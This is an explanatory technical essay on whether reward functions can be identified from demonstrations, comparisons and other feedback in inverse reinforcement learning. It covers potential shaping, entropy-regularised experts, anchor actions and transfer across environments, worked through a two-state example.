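# Can a reward function be identified from demonstrations, and what do negative examples and comparisons add?

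## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what it means to identify one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer watches an agent, such as a commuter or an animal, and looks for a reward function that would explain its choices if the agent were trying to maximise it.

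Several reward functions usually explain the same choices, and watching the agent for longer does not always narrow them down. How far it narrows them depends on what the observer sees and what the observer assumes about the agent.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying

Copying an expert's behaviour is easier than inferring the reward behind it. In behaviour cloning, a learner fits a model to pairs of situations and actions, then uses it to imitate the expert. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this doesn't require assuming the expert's actions were good. But the cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was learned from, so it gives little guidance once the environment changes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this the main argument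 for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics the expert never faced.

Denmark's tax on new cars, an example from economics, has long been one of the highest in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data contain hardly any behaviour under a lower tax to copy, so they cannot show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. In these calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions.

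In a much larger application, for Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report a 16–24% improvement in route quality. This is decent evidence that the fitted reward was useful, but not that it was the travellers' actual reward, because any other reward that led to the same routes would have scored just as well.

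A learner might also hope to do better than the demonstrator. A clone reproduces the expert's slips along with the skill, while a learner that knows the goal can plan its own way there. (This only works if the observer can tell slips from preferences, which is itself an assumption about the agent.)

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave two uses for IRL: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out which reward a natural system optimises. Auditing an artificial system whose aims are uncertain is the same kind of problem as the second use. A reward that merely reproduces the behaviour helps an auditor much less than an apprentice, because the auditor already has a system that behaves that way.

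The question predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Kalman asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control, and economists took up related questions about utility in the 1970s. In machine learning, the usual starting point is *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), which Cao and colleagues credit with observing that the problem is ill-posed. Two years later, Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and proposed the first algorithms. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and used a heuristic to choose the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. The choice within the set therefore comes from the heuristic, not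 the data.

### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A reward function R gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, taking actions a₀, a₁, a₂, collects the return

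R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.5 one step later and 0.25 the step after that. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. The course of states and actions that results is a trajectory.

Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Cao and colleagues point out that this adds nothing within one fixed environment, because averaging over the possible next states gives one number for each state and action. It matters when the transition probabilities change.

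IRL usually takes everything here as known except R. The observer knows the environment and γ, sees behaviour, and wants the reward.

### Identifiability is a question about unlimited data

Suppose an observer sees an agent pass through a state 1,000 times and turn left 700 times. The agent's true probability of turning left might be 0.68 or 0.72. The difference between the observed frequency and the true probability is estimation error, which shrinks toward zero with more observations.

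Identifiability concerns the ambiguity about the reward that remains even with unlimited data. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that the observer knows the agent's policy and the environment exactly, and ask which reward follows. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the observer can learn its policy by counting how often it takes each action there, and can learn the transition probabilities in the same way. If two rewards are still possible once both are known, a larger sample would not distinguish them.

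Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general definition. They treat a source of evidence as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data which that reward would generate in the limit of infinite sampling. The data might be a policy, a distribution over trajectories or a ranking of trajectories. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable to this source when

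f(R₁) = f(R₂).

The function f thus sorts all possible rewards into groups. With perfect evidence, the observer learns which group contains the true reward, but not which member it is. This group is the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards compatible with the evidence. A reward is "identifiable up to a constant" if the members of each group differ only by an added constant.

Here f depends on both the environment and the rule the agent uses to turn its reward into behaviour, so changing either one changes the groups. We therefore can't say whether the reward is identifiable without specifying the evidence and the assumptions. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether IRL works is probably about different choices of f.

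Villin and colleagues give a local version of the same idea, for an expert whose choices vary smoothly with the reward. They look at how much the expert's policy changes when the reward shifts slightly in a given direction. The more the policy changes, the fewer demonstrations an observer needs to estimate the reward in that direction. If the policy doesn't change, no number of demonstrations is enough.

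The simplest failure of identifiability comes from a constant reward. It makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell's heuristic more or less excludes it as implausible, but other rewards that fit the same behaviour look reasonable.

### Potential shaping, and two rewards that look alike

An example environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying always keeps the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5.

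One possible reward, which we can call the staying reward, gives 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, so an agent with this reward likes being in state 2. Another, the arriving reward, gives 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0 for staying anywhere, and −2 for moving out of state 2. An agent with this reward likes getting to state 2 and dislikes leaving it, but gets no reward for being there. The two rewards describe quite different preferences.

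Yet both rewards make it optimal to move to state 2 and stay there. Starting in state 1, an agent that does this collects 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 under the staying reward. Under the arriving reward, it collects 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. If it first spends an extra step in state 1, it gets 0.5 under either reward. In state 2, staying forever gives 2 under the staying reward, while stepping out and coming straight back gives 0.5. Under the arriving reward, the corresponding returns are 0 and −1.5. The action gap is the return an agent loses by taking a given action instead of the best one and acting optimally afterwards. Under both rewards, it is 0.5 for staying in state 1 and 1.5 for leaving state 2.

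This is no accident of the numbers. It is an instance of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied as a way of giving a learning algorithm extra rewards as hints without changing what it ought to learn. (The result itself goes back further, to work by Porteus in 1975, according to the online text *Reward Shaping*.) Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for each step

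γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

Setting Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2 turns the staying reward into the arriving reward:

| State and action | Next state | Staying reward | Added term | Arriving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1, move | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 2, stay | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2, move | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

To see why the added terms do no harm, sum them along a trajectory with the proper discounts:

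[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Since γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as the trajectory continues, leaving −Φ(s₀), as Skalse and colleagues show in their treatment of shaping. The returns of all trajectories that start in the same state therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. In the example, returns from state 1 are the same under both rewards because Φ(1) = 0, and returns from state 2 are lower by 2 under the arriving reward. If a trajectory is cut short, γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, so the argument requires full trajectories.

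Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. If Φ equals c in every state, the added term is the constant γc − c at every step.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If one assumes nothing further about the environment, shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, that is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. But an observer who studies one agent in one known environment assumes more than this, so more rewards than the shaped ones may fit the agent's behaviour.

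### Positive, negative and contrastive feedback

So far the evidence has been positive feedback, which is behaviour that the observer takes to be good. The standard case is an expert's demonstration. Negative feedback is evidence that some behaviour is bad, such as a trajectory labelled a failure. Contrastive feedback is evidence that one behaviour is better than another, without indicating whether either is good or bad. In the two-state environment, a demonstration might show the agent moving to state 2 and staying there, a trajectory labelled a failure might show it staying in state 1 forever, and a comparison might rank the first trajectory above the second.

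To infer a reward from feedback, an observer has to assume how the feedback came about. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the clearest account of this assumption. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options. The observer must specify what the options were, which trajectory each option stands for, and how reliably the person picks the better one. The paper models this reliability with an exponential rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × return) and a higher β means a more reliable person. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option, which gives the optimal expert. A finite β gives a noisy expert, who takes better actions more often but not always.

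In a comparison the options are explicit, but for a demonstration the observer has to assume what they were. Jeon and colleagues usually take them to be all the trajectories the person could have shown. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. A person's choice between a path over the rug and one around it gives information about the rug but not about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more rewards, including those on which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere. That inference depends on the observer assuming the right options. If an agent in state 1 moves to state 2 because the "stay" control is broken, the move carries no information about the reward.

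Negative feedback needs the most interpretation, I think it is fair to say of Jeon and colleagues' catalogue.

A person who calls a trajectory bad has not said what it was worse than, so the observer must assume an alternative. Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person expected over the one they got. They interpret switching a robot off as a preference for what it had done so far, followed by doing nothing, over what it was about to do. Both interpretations turn negative feedback into contrastive feedback. An observer who instead took "bad" to mean a return below some fixed threshold would infer a different set of rewards from the same label.

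The kind of feedback that narrows down the reward most when data are scarce need not be the kind that narrows it down most when data are plentiful. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the space of rewards stayed feasible in a small environment after five pieces of feedback of a single kind. Demonstrations left the smallest region, since each one implies many constraints while a comparison supplies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections to a robot's trajectory and then demonstrations. These results come from one environment with a reward that is linear in a few known features, so the exact ranking may not generalise.

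How reliably the person chooses matters as much as the options. Suppose people prefer "move to state 2 and stay" to "stay in state 1 forever" 73% of the time. Under the exponential rule with β = 1, this implies a difference in return of about 1, which is correct for both the staying and the arriving reward. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 2 will infer a difference of 0.5 from the same 73%, and more data will not correct the mistake. Skalse and colleagues caution that their own results hold only if the data came from the assumed process, and they note that human demonstrators are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly described by the exponential rule. If the agent has biases of an unknown kind, the observer does not know which rule to assume.

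## One expert in one environment

When the observer knows the rule, the simplest case is an expert who never makes a mistake. In the two-state environment, this expert always moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. One visit to each state shows the whole policy, so the only open question is which rewards make that policy optimal.

### What an optimal expert reveals

Ng and Russell gave a condition for the expert's policy to be optimal when rewards depend only on the state. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't raise its return, in any state, by taking a different action once and then going back to the expert's policy. Longer deviations need no separate test, because if one of them raised the return, at least one of its steps would also raise it when taken alone.

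Under a state-only reward, all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so a deviation matters only through the next state. Let R be the list of state rewards, P_E the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, P_a the same matrix under some other action a, and I the identity matrix. The returns from following the expert are (I − γP_E)⁻¹R, and the condition is

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

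In words, the expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

Suppose the reward is x in state 1 and y in state 2, whatever the agent does there. Following the expert then gives a return of x + y from state 1 and 2y from state 2. The condition requires 2y ≥ x + y in both states, or y ≥ x. So however long an observer watches a perfect expert, they can learn only that state 2 is at least as good as state 1.

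The zero reward always passes this test, because every comparison is then a tie. Among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell's heuristic picks the one under which the expert's actions beat the best alternatives by the largest total margin. The size of the rewards needs a cap, since doubling a reward doubles its margin. In the example the margin is 0.5(y − x) in each state, so with a cap of 1 the method returns x = −1 and y = 1. It would return the same values if the agent found the two states almost equally good, with x = 0.9 and y = 1. A wide margin is therefore a reasonable way to choose among rewards, but it isn't evidence that the agent strongly prefers one state to the other.

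### The whole feasible set

Metelli and colleagues took a different approach in 2021. They described all the rewards that fit and left the choice for later. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate the result, which also covers rewards that depend on the action. A reward makes the expert optimal if and only if it has the form

r(s, a) = −gap(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

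where s′ is the next state and E averages over the places the action might lead. The gap is zero for every action the expert uses and can be any non-negative number for an action the expert never uses. V can be any function of the state.

One direction of this result follows directly from the definitions. If V(s) is the best return available from s, then taking action a and continuing optimally returns r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], which falls short of V(s) by the action gap. Rearranging gives the formula. The more important direction is the converse, that every choice of gaps and V produces a reward that fits.

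Both rewards from the example have the same gaps and differ only in V. The staying reward has V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 2, and the arriving reward has V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 0:

| State and action | Gap | V(s) − 0.5V(s′) with V = (1, 2) | Staying reward | V(s) − 0.5V(s′) with V = (1, 0) | Arriving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
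| 2, move | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

The freedom in V is potential shaping again. The gaps are also free, so an optimal expert is consistent with more rewards than shaping alone produces. For example, two different rewards both make the observed policy optimal. The first gives −3 for staying in state 1 and 0 for everything else. Its gaps are 3 and 0, so the agent is penalized for staying in state 1 but loses nothing by leaving state 2. The second gives 1 for doing whatever the expert did and 0 for anything else. Both of its gaps are 1 and V is 2 in both states, so the agent values the two states equally and is rewarded only for taking the expert's actions.

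A reward in this environment consists of four numbers, and so does its decomposition (two gaps and two values of V). The expert's behaviour only requires that the gaps not be negative. An optimal expert provides an exact equation only when it uses two different actions in the same state, because both must then have a gap of zero. Otherwise, its behaviour gives only inequalities. Poiani and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which keeps the gaps and V below 1/(1 − γ), but the observer assumes this restriction rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

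### What mistakes add

An expert who sometimes errs reveals more about the reward than one who never does. If the agent often stays in state 1 when it should move on, but seldom leaves state 2, then leaving state 2 is presumably the worse mistake. To calculate how much worse, the observer needs a rule that relates the reward lost through a mistake to how often the agent makes it.

The usual rule comes from adding a bonus for randomness to what the agent maximises. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy in each state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it takes all actions equally often. The agent that does best under this objective is the noisy expert, with

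π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual noisy policy, and V(s) is its expected return from s before it chooses an action. Both include future bonuses. The constant λ is the inverse of the reliability β from the exponential rule, so the agent makes few mistakes when λ is small.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards produce a given noisy policy. Their Theorem 1 states that for every function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which the noisy expert follows π and has the values v:

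r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Taking logarithms of the policy rule and substituting Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Any reward that generates π therefore has this form, where v is that reward's own value function V.

The other direction has to show that an arbitrary v really works. Build the reward from the formula, let V be the true values of a noisy expert who has this reward, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the discrepancy. Substituting the reward into the equation for V gives

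exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side averages terms that are each at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ < 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere, the true values are v, and the agent follows π.

Counting free numbers makes the theorem plausible. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) of them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the values of v in each state. With 100 states and 10 actions, a noisy expert determines 900 of the reward's 1,000 dimensions. An optimal expert with a single best action in each state determines none of them and only imposes 900 inequalities.

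In the two-state environment, let the agent have the staying reward and λ = 1. Solving for its behaviour, it moves out of state 1 59% of the time and stays in state 2 79% of the time. An agent with the arriving reward does exactly the same. The theorem recovers both rewards from these frequencies, and any number of others:

| State and action | π | log π (the reward if v = 0) | Reward if v = (1.76, 2.46) | Reward if v = (1.76, 0.46) |
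|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.41 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, move | 0.59 | −0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, stay | 0.79 | −0.23 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, move | 0.21 | −1.58 | 0 | −2 |

The frequencies determine the size of the gaps. In state 1, the log-odds of moving are −0.53 + 0.88 = 0.35, and in state 2 the log-odds of staying are 1.35. These are slightly below the optimal expert's 0.5 and 1.5, because an agent that expects to sometimes leave state 2 by mistake gains less from getting there. A reward that makes staying in state 2 and leaving it equally good fits the optimal expert but not this one.

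The action frequencies give no information about v, because changing v(s) raises or lowers every action in state s by the same amount, and choices depend only on differences between actions. Cao and colleagues describe the problem as separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states. The agent may go to state 2 because the move itself is rewarding or because being there is valuable, and both explanations predict the same choices. Additional observations of the agent in a second environment or with a second discount factor can distinguish them.

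### How much rests on the noise rule

The gaps are measured in units of λ, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that no choice data can separate the reward's scale from λ, and they set λ to 1. They also take the discount factor as known, since inferring it from choices needs further assumptions.

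Assuming the wrong form of noise causes a subtler error. Skalse and colleagues distinguish the entropy-regularised expert from a "Boltzmann-rational" one, which also errs according to an exponential rule but evaluates each action as if it would behave perfectly afterwards. With the staying reward, a Boltzmann-rational agent has log-odds of exactly 0.5 and 1.5. If an observer knows that moving gives no reward but mistakes this agent for an entropy-regularised one, the inferred rewards for staying are −0.09 in state 1 and 1.09 in state 2, instead of the true 0 and 1. The error is small, but more data won't remove it.

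In practice, this information is hard to get because it comes from mistakes, and a good expert makes few. With λ = 0.1, the agent in the example leaves state 2 about once in three million visits. In theory those departures determine the gap precisely, but an observer with a realistic amount of data would never see one and could again infer only inequalities.

### Where the noise rule comes from

Economists derived the same rule from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent always takes its best action, but in each period every action has an extra payoff that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. For example, a commuter who normally walks may take a taxi today because of a heavy suitcase. If these hidden payoffs are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that makes the maximum of several random numbers easy to work with), averaging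 over them gives exponential choice probabilities.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this is the same model as the entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, provided the hidden payoffs have mean zero and unit scale. The same reward gives the same distribution over everything the observer can see, so the observer can't tell whether a person varies their choices for the sake of variety or has good reasons that nobody recorded. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that payoffs in discrete choice models are identified only up to a potential, nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues gave the result in the language of reinforcement learning.

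Machine learning has its own derivation, maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008. It selects the most random way of behaving that matches certain observed averages of the expert's behaviour, so as to assume nothing about the expert beyond what the data require. This again leads to exponential choice probabilities.

Some versions make a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues object that this tacitly treats the expert as short-sighted, because it amounts to assuming that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(r(s, a)), the formula from Theorem 1 with a constant v. Kang makes this criticism mainly about environments with random transitions. In the example, a constant v gives the reward in the log π column of the table, up to an added constant. An agent with that reward prefers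 moving in state 1 and staying in state 2, but has no interest in being in state 2 itself. The data cannot rule out this reward, but a researcher who reports it as what the agent wants has assumed, without noticing, that v is constant.

### Assuming that only the state matters

The assumption can also be deliberate. A common one is that the reward depends on the state and not on the action, as it might for a robot judged only on where it ends up.

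Under this assumption, one action can only be more attractive than another because of where it leads. For any two actions a and b in the same state, Theorem 1 then gives

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ(E[v(s′) | a] − E[v(s′) | b]),

so the choice frequencies now do reveal something about v. If a leads to one state for certain and b to another, the log-odds give the difference in v between the two. Such comparisons can be chained together. When the chain reaches every state, v is known up to a constant, and so is the reward.

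Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a series of such links connects them. In an environment with deterministic transitions, state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. When transitions are random, the same holds if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The condition on actions matters because, in an environment with a single action, all states might be linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so there is nothing to learn from.

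An environment fails the test if it alternates between day and night whatever the agent does. No state can lead to both a day state and a night state after the same number of steps, so nothing connects the two groups. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 2 from that of every night state changes the return from each day and the following night by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The agent behaves as before, so the observer can't tell how much it prefers days to nights.

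The two-state environment passes, since both states are one step away from state 1. If the reward is x in state 1 and y in state 2, a noisy expert with λ = 1 has log-odds of 0.5(y − x) for ending up in state 2, wherever it starts. An observer who sees it go there 62% of the time from both states can conclude that y − x = 1. An optimal expert would only have shown that y ≥ x.

But the agent with the staying reward has log-odds of 0.35 in one state and 1.35 in the other, which no state-only reward can produce, so the observer learns that the state-only assumption is false. An advantage of this assumption is that the data can show that it is false, because the equations usually outnumber the unknowns. Cao and colleagues suggest that when no exact solution exists, one could take the v that comes closest, which in a sense makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

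Fu and colleagues built this assumption into a well-known method in 2018, adversarial IRL. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of a learner, while the learner tries to make its steps indistinguishable. The classifier scores each step by

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

in the hope that g will end up as the reward and h will absorb the potential. Kang shows what happens if training succeeds completely under deterministic transitions. The score then equals log π(a|s) (with λ = 1), which the observer could have obtained by counting how often the expert takes each action. The adversarial training adds no information about the reward, so the split into g and h is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

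Kang finds that the guarantee requires four conditions: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, an environment whose states are all linked and reachable, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If g can depend on the action, every shaped version of the reward fits equally well. If transitions are random, h(s′) varies with the next state while log π(a|s) does not, so the score may be unable to match its target. A later variant fixes this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with its predicted average, but the actions must still differ enough to identify h. Cao and colleagues add that Fu and colleagues' original condition is vague about the role of actions and, on some readings, insufficient.

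### Watching an agent with a deadline

Kim and colleagues (2021) showed that the reward can also be identified under a quite different assumption. In their setting, the agent has a fixed number of steps, and its reward function, which may depend on the action as well as the state, is the same at every step.

A deadline helps because fewer future rewards affect each choice as the deadline approaches, and on the last step only the immediate reward matters. Suppose the agent in the example has one step left, with λ = 1 and no reward afterwards. With the staying reward, it is indifferent in state 1 and moves half the time, and in state 2 it stays 73% of the time. With the arriving reward, it moves out of state 1 73% of the time and stays in state 2 88% of the time. The two rewards are easy to tell apart here because the cancellation that hides a potential depends on trajectories that never end.

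The expert's last-step choices show how rewards compare between actions in the same state, and its earlier choices show how they compare between states. Cao and colleagues extend the result from deterministic environments with no final reward to environments with random transitions and any known final reward. Their extension requires that the agent can reach every state by the last step, and that its possible courses of action lead it to spend time in sufficiently varied combinations of states. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach any state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is long enough. In the two-state environment, starting from state 1, d is 1, so two steps are enough.

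This requires more data, though, because learning a policy that changes with the time remaining takes many separate runs, while one long record is enough for a policy that never changes. The reward must also stay constant. If it can vary from step to step, v becomes free again at every step, including the last. A constant reward seems a fair assumption for a game with a fixed number of rounds, but a doubtful one for a person who gets tired.

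### Anchor actions

Econometricians usually deal with v by assuming part of the reward is known. In each state they pick one action, the anchor, and fix its reward, normally at zero. For a shopper, the anchor might be buying nothing. Kang's example is Rust's 1987 study of decisions to replace bus engines. In Kang's account, replacement is the anchor, and the model takes the cost of a new engine as given.

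Magnac and Thesmar showed that one anchor in each state is enough. The argument follows from Theorem 1. If the anchor action a₀ has zero reward, the formula becomes

v(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s′) | a₀].

This has the form of the usual equation for the value of taking the anchor action forever, with −λ log π(a₀|s) in place of the reward. It supplies n additional equations for the n free numbers, and because γ is below 1, they have exactly one solution. The observer solves them for v and substitutes v into Theorem 1 to get the reward of every other action.

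In the example, if the anchor is that moving has reward 0, the equations are v(1) = 0.53 + 0.5v(2) and v(2) = 1.58 + 0.5v(1). Their solution is v = (1.76, 2.46), which gives the staying reward. If the anchor is instead that staying has reward 0, the equations are v(1) = 0.88 + 0.5v(1) and v(2) = 0.23 + 0.5v(2). Their solution is v = (1.76, 0.46), which gives the arriving reward. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the inferred reward depends entirely on the choice of anchor.

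Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction. That's right in the sense that every noisy policy has exactly one reward with the anchor at zero. No behaviour in this environment can therefore show the anchor to be wrong, whereas a state-only reward can fail to fit. But the word "normalisation" can make the assumption sound weaker than it is. Setting a single reward to zero would only fix the starting point of the scale, but setting the anchor action's reward to zero in every state assumes that the action is equally rewarding everywhere, which is a substantive claim about the agent. This is perhaps close to true for a shopper who buys nothing, but whether it is true of staying in state 2 is the point in dispute.

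van der Laan and colleagues generalise the device. Instead of fixing the reward of one action, the analyst can fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for example one that takes all actions equally often. An anchor is the special case in which the reference policy always takes the same action. This widens the choice of what to assume, but the observer still has to supply one true number per state from somewhere other than the demonstrations.

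### Estimation, and larger environments

All of this assumes that π and the transition probabilities are known. In practice the observer estimates both, and recent work is largely about doing that well when there are too many states to list.

Rust's original method tries candidate rewards one at a time, computes how an agent with each reward would behave, and keeps the candidate that best predicts the observed choices. It solves a complete planning problem for every candidate. Kang explains that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. With ten variables, a grid twice as fine in each variable has 1,024 times as many points. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided the repeated planning by computing the differences between actions directly from the choice frequencies, as in Theorem 1. Their method instead needs a good estimate of the transition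 probabilities, which is also hard to get when many variables describe a state.

Fitting the value equation directly to observed steps by least squares avoids estimating transition probabilities, but Kang shows that it is biased. The average squared error on single observed steps equals the error the analyst wants to minimise plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. This extra term depends on the values being fitted and doesn't vanish as data accumulate, so the procedure favours value functions that vary little across possible next states. In 2025, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues proposed a correction that yields a gradient-based method, which can train neural networks. The method still needs an anchor action to identify the reward.

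van der Laan and colleagues look for quantities that don't need an anchor at all. They show that log π can stand in for the reward when comparing policies in the same environment. From state 1, moving to state 2 and staying there returns 1 under both the staying and the arriving reward, and staying in state 1 forever returns 0. With log π as the reward, the returns are −0.76 and −1.76. The levels are different, but the difference is 1 in all three cases, because a potential shifts every policy's return from a given starting state equally. For such quantities they construct estimates with valid confidence intervals while allowing flexible machine-learning models for the policy and the transitions. The theory assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability, which again excludes the near-perfect expert.

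Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many demonstrations are needed when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For an entropy-regularised expert and a task of fixed length, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If transitions are deterministic and the reward has the assumed form, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The method they analyse is convex, and so comparatively easy to compute, but it may waste data when transitions are random. Maximum likelihood probably uses the data better in that case but is non-convex. They leave open whether any method can be both easy to compute and efficient with data. The paper contains no experiments.

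They also link IRL to behaviour cloning. If the candidate rewards are λ log π for every policy π under consideration, which amounts to setting v to zero, IRL and maximum-likelihood cloning become the same optimisation problem.

The same paper extends the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones. Working in a continuous space doesn't seem to make the reward identifiable. Cao and colleagues had already found the same ambiguity in a continuous control problem with quadratic rewards, inspired by Kalman's question of 1964, even after restricting which value functions they allowed.

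The 1/n rate applies only to the part of the reward that can be inferred from behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure a change in the weights in proportion to its effect on behaviour, and show that the directions of change with no effect are the same for all true weights. The two-state environment has such a direction. Let the reward be θ₁ times the staying reward plus θ₂ times the arriving reward. Because these two rewards differ only by a potential, the noisy expert's policy depends only on θ₁ + θ₂. More demonstrations make the estimate of that sum more precise but don't help determine how it is split between θ₁ and θ₂.

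## The same agent in several environments

Two rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Potential shaping has no effect on behaviour in the original environment because the terms it adds cancel along a trajectory, but this cancellation depends on where each action leads. If an action leads somewhere else in the new environment, its reward still includes the potential of the old destination, so the terms no longer cancel.

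Suppose we rewire state 1 of the two-state environment so that "stay" takes the agent to state 2 and "move" keeps it in state 1. State 2 works as before, and each action in each state still earns the same reward under each reward function. Under the staying reward, the agent should now choose "stay" in state 1 and keep choosing it in state 2, for a return of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The arriving reward gives 1 for "move" in state 1, which now leads back to state 1, so the agent can collect this reward at every step, for a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Choosing "stay" would give a return of at most 0, so the agent never leaves state 1.

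One observation of an optimal expert in the rewired state 1 is therefore enough to tell the two rewards apart. With a noisy expert (λ = 1), the observer needs only a little more data, because the expert chooses "stay" 59% of the time under the staying reward and 13% under the arriving reward.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the inferred reward. Suppose the true reward is the staying reward, but an engineer trains a robot on the arriving reward. The robot behaves perfectly in the original environment. After the rewiring, it chooses "move" forever, which earns 2 under the arriving reward but 0 under the true reward, when it could have earned a true reward of 1.

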